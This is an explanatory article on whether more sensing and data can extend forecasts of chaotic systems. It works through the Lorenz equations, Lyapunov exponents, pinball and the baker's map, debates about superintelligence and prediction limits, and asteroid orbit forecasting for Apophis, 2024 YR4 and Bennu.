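# Whether More Sensing and Data Can Restore Predictability in Chaotic Systems

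## Chaotic systems and the argument that sensing cannot make them predictable

A chaotic system follows fixed rules, but nobody can forecast it far ahead because small differences in how it starts grow into large ones. The atmosphere is the best-known example. Others include turbulent fluids, the double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another) and three bodies moving under each other's gravity. Forecasting such a system requires a measurement of its present condition and a rule for how that condition changes over time. Better instruments and more data improve the measurement, but some writers argue that this would extend forecasts only slightly, even for a superintelligence, an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human.

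The state of a system is the full set of numbers that describes it at one moment. A simple pendulum needs only two numbers, its angle and how fast the angle is changing. The state of the atmosphere includes wind, temperature, pressure and humidity everywhere. The path that the state traces as it changes over time is the system's trajectory. If chance plays no part in how the state changes, each state has exactly one future. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace concluded in 1814 that an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every body, and could do the calculations, would find nothing uncertain in the future or the past.

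Forecasters never know the exact state of a system. They start from an estimate of it, called the initial condition (weather services call it the analysis). In many systems, a small error in this estimate hardly matters. For example, a slightly wrong launch angle puts a cannonball slightly off target. In a chaotic system, the error grows at a rate roughly proportional to its size, and so roughly exponentially, until the forecast bears no relation to what happens.

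### Lorenz's three equations

The standard picture comes from the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who published "Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow" in the Journal of the Atmospheric Sciences in 1963. He considered a layer of fluid that is warm at the bottom and cool at the top, and stripped the equations for its motion down to three. The state consists of three numbers, x, y and z, and each equation gives the rate at which one of them changes. The number x measures how fast the fluid turns over, and its sign gives the direction:

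dx/dt = 10(y − x)

The number y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid:

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

The number z measures how far the temperature profile from bottom to top departs from a straight line:

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The model is useful because anyone can run it on a small computer and watch chaos happen, though it is not a realistic model of the atmosphere.

In such a run, x swings around a positive value for a few turns, then around a negative one, then crosses back, and the number of turns on each side never settles into a repeating pattern. A plot of the trajectory in three dimensions has two lobes, like a butterfly's wings. Nearly all runs, even from very different starting values, end up winding around these lobes, which together make up the system's attractor.

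Suppose two runs of the Lorenz system start a millionth of a unit apart. Their plots coincide for some time, until one run crosses to the other lobe a turn earlier than the other, and after that their paths are unrelated. *The Lorenz Attractor and the Limits of Prediction* estimates that this divergence loses about 1.3 bits of knowledge per unit of model time. Losing one bit means that the error has doubled, so the doubling time is about 0.77 units. An error needs 23 doublings, or about 18 units of time, to grow from a millionth to ten, which is a sizeable part of the attractor's width. The same rate can be expressed as a Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which a very small error grows along one direction of the state space (the space that has one axis for each number in the state). A positive largest exponent is the working definition of chaos. The exponent is an average,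 and some parts of the attractor amplify errors much faster than others, so some forecasts last longer than others.

The separation between the two runs cannot grow beyond the width of the attractor, because both runs stay on it. Forecasters say the error has saturated when a forecast is no closer to the truth than a randomly chosen plausible state. The forecast may be too poor to use well before then. The forecast horizon is the time until the error passes a stated tolerance, so it depends on the user as well as the system. Someone who only wants to know which lobe the trajectory will be on can look further ahead than someone who needs x to three decimal places.

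Forecasts can also fail because of model error, which comes from wrong or missing equations. If a forecaster ran Lorenz's equations from a perfect initial condition but with a parameter of 28.1 instead of 28, the forecast would still diverge from the truth. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) lists sources of small uncertainties, most of which are not failures of measurement. Instruments have finite precision, but theories may also fail outside the conditions in which people have tested them, computer solutions contain numerical error, outside forces act on the system, and heat and quantum effects add noise.

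More sensing directly reduces initial-condition error. It can also reduce model error, though more slowly, because a long archive of observations lets modellers find which equations are wrong. Where model error dominates, measuring the initial state more accurately improves forecasts little, because the faulty equations add new error at every step.

### What more sensing could buy

A longer forecast is the benefit that people usually have in mind, and it is the one that chaos makes expensive.

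Sensing also gives an up-to-date estimate of a system's current state. An observer who keeps watching the Lorenz system can know roughly where it is at every moment, even though a forecast from any single moment eventually fails. For many purposes that is enough. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives cloud seeding as an example of partial control over a chaotic system, and notes that anyone who wanted to control the weather would have to adjust their inputs every day to keep up with the growing uncertainty. They would need a new estimate of the weather's current state each day, but would have little use for a forecast of its state a month ahead.

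Chaos interferes far less with predicting statistics, such as how often x is positive, how widely it swings, or how many days of rain a place gets in an average March. In *Natural Variability and Chaos* (2014), a series of articles on climate, the blogger Science of Doom points out that the equations can determine the statistics over an infinitely long period even while those of any shorter period vary a great deal. A long record therefore helps, while a single very precise snapshot adds almost nothing. Heninger and Johnson argue that even the statistics can't be reliably predicted in two kinds of chaotic system: non-stationary ones, whose statistics themselves change unpredictably, and multistable ones, which settle into different kinds of behaviour depending on how they start.

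### The argument against sensing

The case against relying on better measurement runs as follows.

1. In a chaotic system, small errors in the initial condition grow exponentially until the forecast saturates.
2. The return on precision is therefore logarithmic: each tenfold improvement in accuracy adds the same fixed amount of forecast time.
3. In some systems the return stops altogether, at a finite horizon that no improvement in the initial condition can push back.
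4. Measuring enough of the state, and merging the measurements into one estimate, is costly.
5. Beyond some point, therefore, more sensing is not worth its price, even for a superintelligence.

The points about error growth, logarithmic returns and a minimum level of uncertainty come from Heninger and Johnson, who wrote for the research group AI Impacts. They conclude that a chaotic system offers "diminishing returns to intelligence". The point about resources is older. Sotala's review *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, drafted in 2016 and later published in Physica Scripta, traces the general argument to Anderson (2010) and the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence (2016). They argue that because the world is unpredictable, any planner must spend exponentially more resources on a vastly growing number of possibilities, so past a certain point extra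 intelligence brings little benefit. Sotala also cites Martela's (2016) claim that many kinds of prediction require exponentially more measurements to see further ahead.

Errors in Lorenz's equations grow exponentially as a matter of mathematics. For real systems, researchers have to show that this happens, and AI Impacts concedes that this is hard outside fluids. Markets and large food webs look unpredictable, but it is difficult to tell whether the cause is chaos or noise. Whether chaos limits useful forecasts also depends on how fast errors grow. Convection in the Earth's mantle may well be chaotic, but AI Impacts thinks its Lyapunov time (the time in which a small error grows about 2.7-fold) is unlikely to be under 100,000 years, so chaos there doesn't limit any forecast that people care about. The Lyapunov time for chaos in networks of neurons is typically under a second.

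The Lorenz system illustrates the logarithmic return. If the starting measurement is a thousand times more accurate, the error must double ten more times to reach the same size, which adds less than 8 units of model time to a forecast that already lasted 18. Guinn (2020), in *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, tested an even simpler rule, in which each new value is the square of the last one minus 1.9. He treated the values as positions in metres, one per second, and counted how long a forecast stayed within 50 per cent of the truth. With a starting error of one angstrom, a ten-billionth of a metre, it lasted 49 seconds. A million times more accuracy extended that to 74 seconds. Measuring down to the Planck length, which Guinn takes as the smallest length that any instrument could resolve, made the forecast only 3.14 times as long as with the angstrom error.

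Guinn infers from results like these that superintelligent machines may be "only minimally, if at all" more capable than people. The inference is weak because his comparison starts from a precision that people reach only in special cases. His figures imply about four extra seconds of prediction for every tenfold gain in accuracy. A forecaster who can measure only to the millimetre would therefore see some 20 seconds ahead, and could more than double that horizon by measuring to the angstrom. When the horizon grows logarithmically with precision, the remaining gain depends on how coarse present measurements are, and for most of the natural world they are very coarse. Guinn himself grants that a small lead can be valuable, since a machine that foresees the stock market five seconds ahead of its rivals can dominate trading.

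A much stronger claim, that better measurements can stop extending the forecast altogether, also goes back to Lorenz. In 1969 he proposed that in certain fluids with motions of many sizes, two nearly identical states become as different as two randomly chosen ones within a finite time "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* contrasts this with his three-equation model of 1963, which can be predicted as far ahead as desired if the initial error is small enough. Lorenz put the limit for the atmosphere at roughly two weeks, according to *The coyote who found chaos* (2026), an essay on his discovery.

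Heninger and Johnson derive a different limit on prediction from quantum physics. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and chaos can amplify it to everyday size surprisingly fast, as in the game of pinball that Heninger (2023) analyses in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. Lorenz's limit comes from the way the fluid moves and would remain even without quantum physics. The quantum limit applies even to systems with only a few moving parts, though it may lie very far in the future.

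Most systems of interest have far more than three variables, which makes them expensive to measure. Sotala notes that weather forecasters can make only a limited number of observations relative to the atmosphere's degrees of freedom (the separate quantities that would have to be known to fix its state). They must combine those observations with a forecast to estimate everything they did not observe, a procedure called data assimilation. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, accepts much of the argument in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects that even very powerful AI could predict a typical chaotic system only marginally further ahead than people and computers do today. Yet he treats a shortage of data as a limit that may loosen over time, because intelligence can build tools that collect more of it. A superintelligence that made sensors cheaper would reduce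 the expense of measurement but would still face the same mathematics.

The conclusion about price is therefore partly economic. If each extra day of forecast costs ten times as much as the day before and is worth about the same, an extra day must eventually cost more than it is worth. The argument does not establish at what forecast length this happens, or whether current practice is close to it.

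Sotala makes the same point against the wider argument, writing that limits to prediction do not imply that humans are close to those limits. Part of his evidence, detailed in his 2016 preprint, comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest on world events, in which the best participants predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the rest predicted events 100 days away. However, nobody has measured how chaotic these political questions are, and the best participants did better because of their reasoning, not because they had better instruments. His other example, weather forecasting, is more relevant. Forecasters once relied mostly on guesswork and intuition, and modern meteorological theory gave them reliable cues even though the atmosphere remained just as chaotic.

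### The reply that the argument proves too much

Critics object that arguments from chaos prove too much. The boldest version is that chaos is common, plans depend on predictions, and nobody can predict a chaotic system for long, so no superintelligence could plan far or achieve much. The same reasoning would imply that humans cannot achieve much either. But people farm, sail and fly in a world full of chaotic systems, and some have walked on the Moon. Either one of the premises is false or the conclusion is much weaker than it sounds.

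The critics think people manage by finding the regularities that chaos leaves intact and basing their plans on those. Where there are none, people arrange matters so that they don't need the forecast. One reader commenting on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* observes that people deal with the weather partly by forecasting it better and partly by developing ways to handle whatever weather comes. The open question is how much regularity remains for a more capable mind to find. An argument that little remains would have to allow for the progress people still expect to make by themselves, and it would have to rule out every way of avoiding or altering a chaotic system.

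Heninger and Johnson make a more limited claim, and say outright that chaos does not make intelligence useless. AI Impacts likewise holds that the marginal benefit of more intelligence declines in a chaotic setting, and considers it unlikely that humans using narrow AI could compete effectively with a superintelligence. It argues that chaos makes some human behaviour impossible to predict, but acknowledges that parts of the brain may not be behaving chaotically and that some of the chaos may have predictable statistics.

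The claim about sensing is only that a barometer ten times as accurate extends the forecast by a fixed amount, and the fact that sailors cross oceans is not evidence against it. The objection is stronger against the judgment of whether better sensing is worth its cost, since that judgment counts only hours of forecast. Another commenter on the essay says that because small differences grow, someone who knows a chaotic system's state and rules well enough can push it where they like with a very weak force. A further reader agrees, but only for as long as the pushing continues, since a chaotic system that loses contact with its controller stops doing what the controller wanted. On that account, the controller has to keep measuring for as long as they want control, and the benefit never appears as a longer forecast.

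## Why a longer forecast needs exponentially finer measurement

The logarithmic return on precision follows from one assumption, that a small error always grows at a rate proportional to its own size. If λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the constant of proportionality, then

error(t) = initial error × exp(λt)

where t is the time since the forecast began. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the user's tolerance. Putting the tolerance on the left-hand side and solving for the time gives the forecast horizon T:

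T = (1/λ) × ln(tolerance / initial error)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The initial error sits inside the logarithm, so halving it adds a fixed amount, (ln 2)/λ, which is the doubling time. The same result follows without any algebra. A forecast that starts with half the error takes one doubling time to reach the error that the old forecast started with, and from then on it repeats the old forecast's history. This holds whether the old error was a kilometre or a micron. Loosening the tolerance works in the same way: a user who can live with twice the error gains one doubling time without buying any instruments.

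Multiplying the forecast horizon requires much larger gains in measurement precision than extending it by a fixed time. A forecaster whose initial error is a thousandth of the tolerance must reduce that error to a millionth of the tolerance to forecast twice as far, and to a trillionth to forecast four times as far.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Pinball is a standard teaching example of chaos. *Overture*, the opening chapter of the textbook ChaosBook, uses it to motivate most of the ideas that follow. In the physicist's version, a ball moves at constant speed over a flat, frictionless board and bounces between three discs at the corners of a triangle. According to Chalkdust's *Chaotic scattering*, the physicist Pierre Gaspard and the chemist Stuart Rice were the first to analyse this arrangement in detail.

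Heninger considers discs with a radius of 2 cm and gaps of 5 cm between them, and two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. Because the discs are curved, the balls strike the first one at angles that differ by at least d divided by the radius, and reflection doubles that difference. By the time the balls have crossed the 5 cm to the next disc, they are at least 2 × 5 / 2 = 5 times as far apart as before. Each bounce therefore multiplies the uncertainty in a ball's position by at least five.

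If the uncertainty starts at the width of an atom, a ten-billionth of a metre, it grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than a disc's radius, so if one ball hits a disc dead centre, a ball that started an atom's width away misses it. With time counted in bounces, λ is ln 5, or about 1.6, so a thousandfold better measurement adds ln 1000 / ln 5, or about 4.3 predictable bounces. A launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre gives about three predictable bounces, and improving it a millionfold, to the width of an atom, adds fewer than nine.

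Heninger thinks the uncertainty principle would stop anyone from going beyond that. Treating the ball as a quantum wave doesn't help, since the wave spreads at the same rate as the gap between the two balls.

The calculation assumes that nobody touches the ball. Heninger notes that professional players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at ramps that bring it back, which keeps it out of the chaotic part of the board. After each catch they start again with a small error, so they can play well without ever needing to predict 12 bounces ahead.

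### From precision to readings

A forecaster can get a more accurate starting estimate by using a better instrument or by averaging more readings from the same one. If N readings have independent random errors, the errors partly cancel, and the typical error of the average is that of a single reading divided by the square root of N. Four readings halve the error and a hundred cut it tenfold. Extending the forecast by one error-doubling time therefore takes four times as many readings.

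Suppose errors double every two days. Extending the forecast by ten days allows five more doublings, so the initial measurement must be 2⁵ = 32 times as precise. Achieving that by averaging independent readings takes 32² = 1,024 times as many readings.

| Extra forecast time | Precision | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 2 times | 4 times |
| 4 days | 4 times | 16 times |
| 10 days | 32 times | 1,024 times |
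| 20 days | 1,024 times | about 1 million times |
| 30 days | 32,768 times | about 1 billion times |

Old readings add little. A reading from one doubling time ago, carried forward with perfect equations, now has twice its original error, so it should get a quarter of the weight of a fresh one. A reading from two doubling times ago should get a sixteenth. An endless record of readings, one per doubling time, therefore contains only 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 as much information about the growing error as the latest reading alone, which reduces the error of the estimate by about 13 per cent. Smith (2003), in *Predictability and Chaos*, reports the general result that some uncertainty about the present state always remains, even with a perfect model and noisy observations reaching back into the infinite past. The extra readings therefore have to be taken close to the start of the forecast.

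The square-root rule also fails if the readings share an error. Suppose each thermometer has a random error of 1 degree, and all of them also read 0.1 degrees too warm because the maker calibrated them against the same faulty reference. Averaging a million readings reduces the random error to a thousandth of a degree, but the average is still 0.1 degrees too warm. The ten extra days in the table would require an error of about 0.03 degrees, which no number of readings can achieve. Averaging can reduce the error by a factor of ten at most, which adds about 6.6 days to the forecast. A hundred readings are enough to add about 5.6 days.

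Averaging over many thermometers works when their faults are independent, but it doesn't remove a bias they all share. A large network of identical sensors can therefore be much less useful than its size suggests. Improving the measurement further requires finding the bias, for example by comparing the thermometers with a different kind of instrument.

### When the error is no longer small

The formula for the horizon is exact only for infinitesimally small errors. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* that both the initial error and the tolerance must be small for it to hold. The baker's map, a simple system, shows what goes wrong otherwise. Each step stretches a square of dough with sides of length 1 to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle, and stacks one half on the other. Two points that start 0.001 apart horizontally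 are 0.002 apart after one step and 0.512 apart after nine, unless a cut falls between them first. After the tenth step, the formula gives a distance of 1.024, which is wider than the square. The formula works well for a tolerance of 0.1, giving between six and seven steps of useful forecast.

*Uncertainty dynamics and predictability in chaotic systems* (Smith, Ziehmann and Fraedrich, 1999) objects to the usual argument on similar grounds. An error that stays infinitesimal never spoils a forecast, so any real limit must come from errors large enough to matter, and the Lyapunov exponent doesn't describe those.

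One remedy is to let the growth rate depend on the size of the error. Researchers run many pairs of simulations and record the average time that an error of size δ takes to grow by some fixed factor r, such as 2. The logarithm of r divided by that time is the finite-size Lyapunov exponent, λ(δ). The horizon is then the total time that the error spends passing through every size between its starting value and the tolerance:

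T = ∫ dδ / (δ λ(δ))

If λ(δ) is constant, this reduces to the logarithmic formula. Valadão and colleagues explain that in systems with a single characteristic time, λ(δ) is constant for small errors and falls to zero only as the error nears the size of the attractor. Lorenz's three equations are such a system, so the logarithmic formula applies to most of a forecast that starts from an accurate measurement. In turbulent fluids, however, smaller errors grow faster, so the formula fails.

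### Easy and hard starting points

The Lyapunov exponent is an average, so very different systems can have the same one. Smith gives three examples with equal exponents. In the first, the error doubles at every step. In the second, it stays the same half the time and quadruples the other half. In the third, it halves nine times out of ten and otherwise grows by a factor of 2¹⁹, about half a million. Most short forecasts of the third system become more accurate as they go along, but a few fail immediately.

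In an earlier paper, Smith built a more systematic version, a family of maps he calls the baker's apprentice. These maps stretch a small part of the dough enormously and barely stretch the rest. In one of them, errors grow by less than 7 per cent in a step from 15 out of every 16 starting points, and by a factor of 65,536 from the other one. Its Lyapunov exponent is slightly larger than that of the ordinary baker's map, so it is less predictable by the usual measure, but it is far easier to forecast from most starting points.

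In the Lorenz system, too, how fast errors grow depends on where the system is. *Local optimal prediction* (Smith, 1994) mapped how long a tiny error takes to double from different points on the attractor, and found times from under one unit to more than eight. The slow and fast points form orderly bands, so a forecaster who knows roughly where the system is can tell whether the next forecast is likely to last. While errors are small, halving the initial measurement error halves the error at every later moment. This extends the forecast by the time the error takes to double around the moment when the old forecast would have failed. Depending on where the trajectory is by then, that can be less than one unit of time or more than eight.

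Dividing 1 by the average doubling rate can badly misstate the typical doubling time. Suppose errors double in one day for half of all starting states and in ten days for the other half. The average doubling time is 5.5 days, but the average rate is 0.55 doublings a day, and dividing 1 by that gives 1.8 days.

Smith, Ziehmann and Fraedrich proved that the Lorenz attractor even has regions where tiny errors in every direction shrink, and that two other well-known chaotic systems have no such regions. Smith showed this shrinking with an ensemble of 512 forecasts, started from slightly different states that could not be distinguished using the observations. The forecasts spread out at first, then drew together, so that the forecast for 0.4 time units ahead was more accurate than the one for 0.2. By 0.7 time units a few of them had crossed to the other lobe, and the ensemble later split between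 the two lobes.

Ziehmann, Smith and Kurths (2000), in *Localized Lyapunov exponents and the prediction of predictability*, studied these favourable regions in two simple chaotic systems, the Ikeda map and the Hénon map. At about 1.5 per cent of points on the Ikeda attractor, every tiny error shrinks over the next step. To test errors of realistic size, they carried 128 slightly wrong starting positions forward four steps from each point, and the favourable regions stayed recognisable until the errors were a fair fraction of the attractor's width. In the Hénon map, though, the share of points from which every tiny error is still smaller after n steps falls exponentially with n. Good starting points mostly lengthen short forecasts, because over a long forecast the trajectory passes through both good and bad regions and errors grow at close to the average rate.

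Data can help identify states that are easy to forecast from, even when nobody knows the equations. Dong, Faranda and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Dynamical Systems*, search a long record for past states that resemble a given one, then calculate the share that are still close to its trajectory some time later. A share near 1 means that the state is easy to forecast at that range. The method requires knowing what the given state did next, so it can't be used directly on a live forecast, but they propose a workaround. Smith used a record of 8,192 measurements from a laser to predict its output four steps ahead. He adjusted the number of similar past moments he used to suit the current state, which cut the average error by 6 per cent, a modest gain that needed no better instrument.

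### Growing and shrinking directions

In most chaotic systems, errors grow only in some directions. In the baker's map, a horizontal error doubles at each step while a vertical one halves. After ten steps, a small vertical error has shrunk by a factor of about a thousand, so a long forecast benefits from a more accurate measurement of a point's horizontal position but hardly at all from a more accurate measurement of its height.

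The Lorenz system has three Lyapunov exponents, one for each variable in its state. The largest is about 0.9, so errors in that direction grow exponentially, and it is the only direction in which a longer forecast requires exponentially finer measurement. Another exponent is zero, because an error along the trajectory only makes the forecast slightly early or late. The three must add up to −(10 + 1 + 8/3), or about −13.7, the combined rate at which the three variables damp themselves, so the last is about −14.6. An error in that direction shrinks roughly two-million-fold in one unit of time.

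A real error usually has both growing and shrinking parts, and the total can fall until the growing part dominates. Valadão and colleagues demonstrated this in a simplified model of turbulence that has one velocity for each size of eddy. They placed a small error in eddies so tiny that viscosity damps them, and averaged over 1,000 runs. The error shrank before it began to grow, and when they started it in the smallest eddies, it shrank by several orders of magnitude.

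Errors can also grow faster than the Lyapunov exponent implies. Ziehmann and colleagues proved that the average growth rate along the fastest-growing direction at each starting point is at least as large as the exponent over any fixed period, and usually larger over the short periods that forecasts cover. Weather centres in Europe and North America were already computing growth rates over fixed periods every day at the time. A measurement that reduces error in the fastest-growing directions lengthens the forecast more than an equally precise measurement elsewhere.

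## Why measurement keeps paying off for asteroid orbits

Astronomers forecast the positions of asteroids decades ahead, and a few more nights of telescope observations can make a forecast many times more accurate. This is possible because a small error in an asteroid's estimated orbit grows roughly in proportion to elapsed time for years at a time, rather than exponentially. Chaos becomes important only when the asteroid passes close to a planet.

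### Fitting an orbit to sightings

Six numbers describe an asteroid's state, three for its position and three for its velocity. A telescope image gives only the asteroid's direction, as two angles measured against the background stars. At least three sightings are needed to supply six numbers, but astronomers use every sighting they have. A computer predicts the direction for each sighting, divides the mismatch with the observed direction by that sighting's expected error, and squares the result. It adjusts the six numbers to make the total of these squares as small as possible. Vavilov, Liu and Hestroffer (2025) point out in *Reweighting the Observations* that the fit depends on how much weight each sighting gets.

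Many slightly different orbits fit the sightings of an asteroid almost equally well. Together they form an uncertainty region that soon becomes long and thin, because an asteroid on a larger orbit takes longer to go round. By Kepler's third law, a 1 per cent error in the size of the orbit becomes a 1.5 per cent error in the period. On a nearly circular orbit, if the estimated radius is wrong by 1 km, the predicted position slips by 3π km, or about 9.4 km, with every lap. After ten laps it is off by about 94 km along the orbit but still only about 1 km across it. Astronomers therefore usually know an asteroid's path much better than they know when it will reach a given point on it.

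An error in an asteroid's estimated orbital period makes its predicted position drift in proportion to time, so halving that error doubles the forecast horizon. In a chaotic system, the horizon grows logarithmically with measurement precision, so halving the initial error would add only one error-doubling time.

Astronomers find the period by comparing sightings made at different times, so they can improve it without a better telescope. The time between the first and last sightings is called the observed arc. Suppose two sightings each fix the asteroid's position along its orbit to within 100 km. With an arc of one year, the forecast error grows by about 140 km a year. With an arc of ten years, it grows by about 14 km a year. Between planetary encounters, an asteroid's oldest sightings are therefore often the most useful, whereas old readings soon become almost useless in a system with exponential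 error growth.

### Close encounters and keyholes

A close pass by a planet makes the error in an asteroid's predicted position grow much faster. Two copies of an asteroid on the same orbit, one slightly ahead of the other, reach the Earth's neighbourhood at different times and pass it at different distances, so its gravity bends their paths by different amounts. They leave on orbits with different periods and drift apart much faster than before. Each close encounter multiplies the error, so a series of encounters makes it grow exponentially in the long run.

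A keyhole is a small region near a planet where the planet's gravity sends a passing asteroid onto an orbit that brings it back to hit the planet years later. The best-known example is for Apophis, an asteroid more than 300 metres across that will pass close to the Earth on 13 April 2029. The flyby will lengthen its orbital period from about 0.9 years to about 1.2. If the new period were almost exactly seven-sixths of a year, Apophis would complete six orbits in seven years and meet the Earth again in April 2036. The keyhole for that collision was about 600 metres wide.

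The keyhole's width shows how much the flyby magnifies errors. Paths that cross a strip 600 metres wide in 2029 would spread across the Earth's diameter, 12,756 km, by 2036. A single encounter therefore magnifies errors more than 20,000 times, or over 14 doublings. Knowing where Apophis would be in 2036 required an extremely accurate forecast for 2029. Ruling out a 2036 collision was easier, since it only required showing that Apophis would miss the keyhole.

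### Apophis, from 2004 to 2021

Astronomers discovered Apophis in June 2004. In late December, with few sightings to go on, they put its chance of hitting the Earth in 2029 as high as 2.7 per cent, according to Borzych's review for NASA, *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025). Within days, they ruled out that impact without any new observations, because they found Apophis in archived images taken three months before its discovery, which extended the observed part of its orbit (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, 2026).

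The 2036 keyhole still left a chance of impact that year. In 2009, after astronomers had remeasured old images, the estimated chance fell from 1 in 45,000 to about four in a million. Observations in 2013 then ruled out a 2036 impact, as ScienceAlert's *It's Official* notes. A chance of a few in a million remained for 2068, partly because heat escaping from the asteroid was slowly changing its orbit.

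Radar removed that last doubt in March 2021. A radar dish bounces radio waves off an asteroid and times the echo, which gives the distance, something an ordinary image doesn't show. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory measured the distance to Apophis to within about 150 metres from 17 million km away, or roughly one part in 100 million. Apophis will pass about 32,000 km above the Earth's surface in 2029, closer than some satellites. The radar measurements reduced the uncertainty in its position for that year from hundreds of kilometres to a few, and the laboratory ruled out any impact for at least a century.

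### 2024 YR4 and the probability that rose before it fell

A survey telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed the Earth at about twice the Moon's distance. It is about 60 metres across, large enough to devastate a city. Astronomers soon calculated that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032, and they repeatedly revised the probability over the next two months.

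| Date | Chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 |
|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | about 0.05% |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% |
| 27 January | 1% |
| 29 January | 1.3% |
| Early February | 1.9% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 20 February | below 1% |
| 24 February | 0.004% |

All the figures except the last come from Borzych's chronology, and the last is from the International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025). The European Space Agency (ESA) calculated the probability separately, and its estimate peaked at 2.8 per cent. ESA (2025) reported that the estimate fell to 1.4 and then 0.16 per cent within a couple of days, and to 0.001 per cent by 25 February.

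ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) explains that this pattern is common. Suppose an asteroid could be anywhere along a strip a million kilometres long when it reaches the Earth's orbit, with every point equally likely. If the Earth lies on the strip, it covers about 1.3 per cent of the length, so the probability of impact is 1.3 per cent. If new sightings shorten the strip to 400,000 km and the Earth is still on it, the probability rises to 3.2 per cent. It rises because astronomers have ruled out some of the places where the asteroid would have missed, not because its path has changed. If the asteroid is going to miss, the strip eventually becomes too short to include the Earth, and the probability drops sharply. In mid-January, before most of the rise in 2024 YR4's impact probability, the NASA orbit specialist Davide Farnocchia calculated a 70 per cent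 chance that it would exceed 1 per cent.

By the end of January, astronomers had plenty of recent sightings. According to Micheli and colleagues, the few early ones, made when the asteroid was close to the Earth, now limited the accuracy of the forecast. Astronomers therefore remeasured the first images and found a faint streak in one taken on 25 December. Its position was uncertain by 1.6 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), about 16 times worse than the good new measurements, but it still helped because it was earlier. Observers also searched archives from 2012, 2016 and 2020 without finding the asteroid. In all, 63 observing stations reported 504 observations in under six months. The February measurements that ended the alert required some of the largest telescopes on the ground.

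The radar specialist Lance Benner told Borzych that the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico, which collapsed in 2020, would probably have ruled out the threat from asteroid 2024 YR4 early on. The remaining suitable radar, at Goldstone in California, could have detected the asteroid only until about 29 December, before anyone knew that it mattered. NASA also considered pointing its Lucy spacecraft at the asteroid, which might have improved the orbit tenfold, but didn't pursue the idea because a month of ground observations was expected to bring the same improvement at less cost and risk.

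### The Moon impact that Webb ruled out

After astronomers ruled out an Earth impact by asteroid 2024 YR4 in 2032, a collision with the Moon on the same day remained possible. The estimated probability was 4.3 per cent after the spring of 2025, when the asteroid became too faint for ground-based telescopes until 2028. In *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) ruled out the collision two years early, using James Webb Space Telescope observations from 18 and 26 February 2026.

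Before those observations, the asteroid's position along the uncertain direction in 2032 had a standard deviation of 23,000 km. Positions that would lead to a lunar impact covered about 2,600 km of that range, some 10,000 km from the most likely position. Treating the range as a bell curve gives an impact chance of about 4 per cent, in line with the official figure. Webb lengthened the observation arc by eight months and cut the standard deviation 32-fold, to 720 km. The new best estimate is about 28 standard deviations from the nearest path that would hit the Moon. De Wit and colleagues put the miss distance at 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, give or take 800 km. NASA (2026) stresses that the observations changed only how precisely astronomers knew the asteroid's path.

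The extra eight months helped so much because the asteroid had moved a long way round its orbit since the last sighting, and its possible orbits had spread far enough apart for Webb to distinguish them. Astronomers could predict its position on the sky in February 2026 to within 0.7 arcseconds, and each of Webb's eight exposures measured it to about 0.05 arcseconds.

### Heat, Bennu and the limits of the force model

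Once an asteroid has been observed over a long enough arc, the largest remaining error may come from the equations of motion instead of the observations. For small asteroids, the main difficulty is the Yarkovsky effect, a slight push from re-emitted heat. Sunlight warms the surface, which gives off most of that heat later, after rotation has carried the warm side into the afternoon. The escaping heat pushes the asteroid forward or backward along its orbit, depending on which way it spins, so the orbit slowly grows or shrinks.

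Bennu, about 490 metres across, is the best-measured example. NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft spent more than two years near it, and radio tracking of the spacecraft determined Bennu's distance from the Earth to within metres. In a 2021 paper in Icarus, Farnocchia and colleagues calculated that the Yarkovsky effect shrinks the average radius of Bennu's orbit by 284.6 metres a year, with an uncertainty of 0.2 metres.

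A push this small matters because its effects accumulate. The orbit's size and period change in proportion to time, so the error along the orbit from ignoring the push grows with the square of time. Bennu's orbit shrinks by some 340 metres on each lap of about 1.2 years. Over a century, the formula for slippage gives a shift of about 11,000 km along the orbit, nearly the Earth's diameter, and a forecast that ignored the push would be wrong by that much. The remaining uncertainty in the measured push adds only about 8 km.

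Even so, the forecast becomes much less certain after Bennu's close pass by the Earth in 2135, which will magnify any remaining error. The team estimated a 1 in 1,750 chance of an impact before 2300, and a 1 in 2,700 chance on the most dangerous single date, in September 2182.

Nobody has yet detected the Yarkovsky effect on 2024 YR4. De Wit and colleagues allowed for the range of pushes that an asteroid of its size might receive, and this added only 5 per cent to the uncertainty for 2032. According to Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, the effect may become measurable at future encounters, and no impact with the Earth or the Moon is possible for at least a hundred years. With a long record of an asteroid's drift, astronomers can measure the force that causes it, which also reduces model error.

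### What the Rubin Observatory adds

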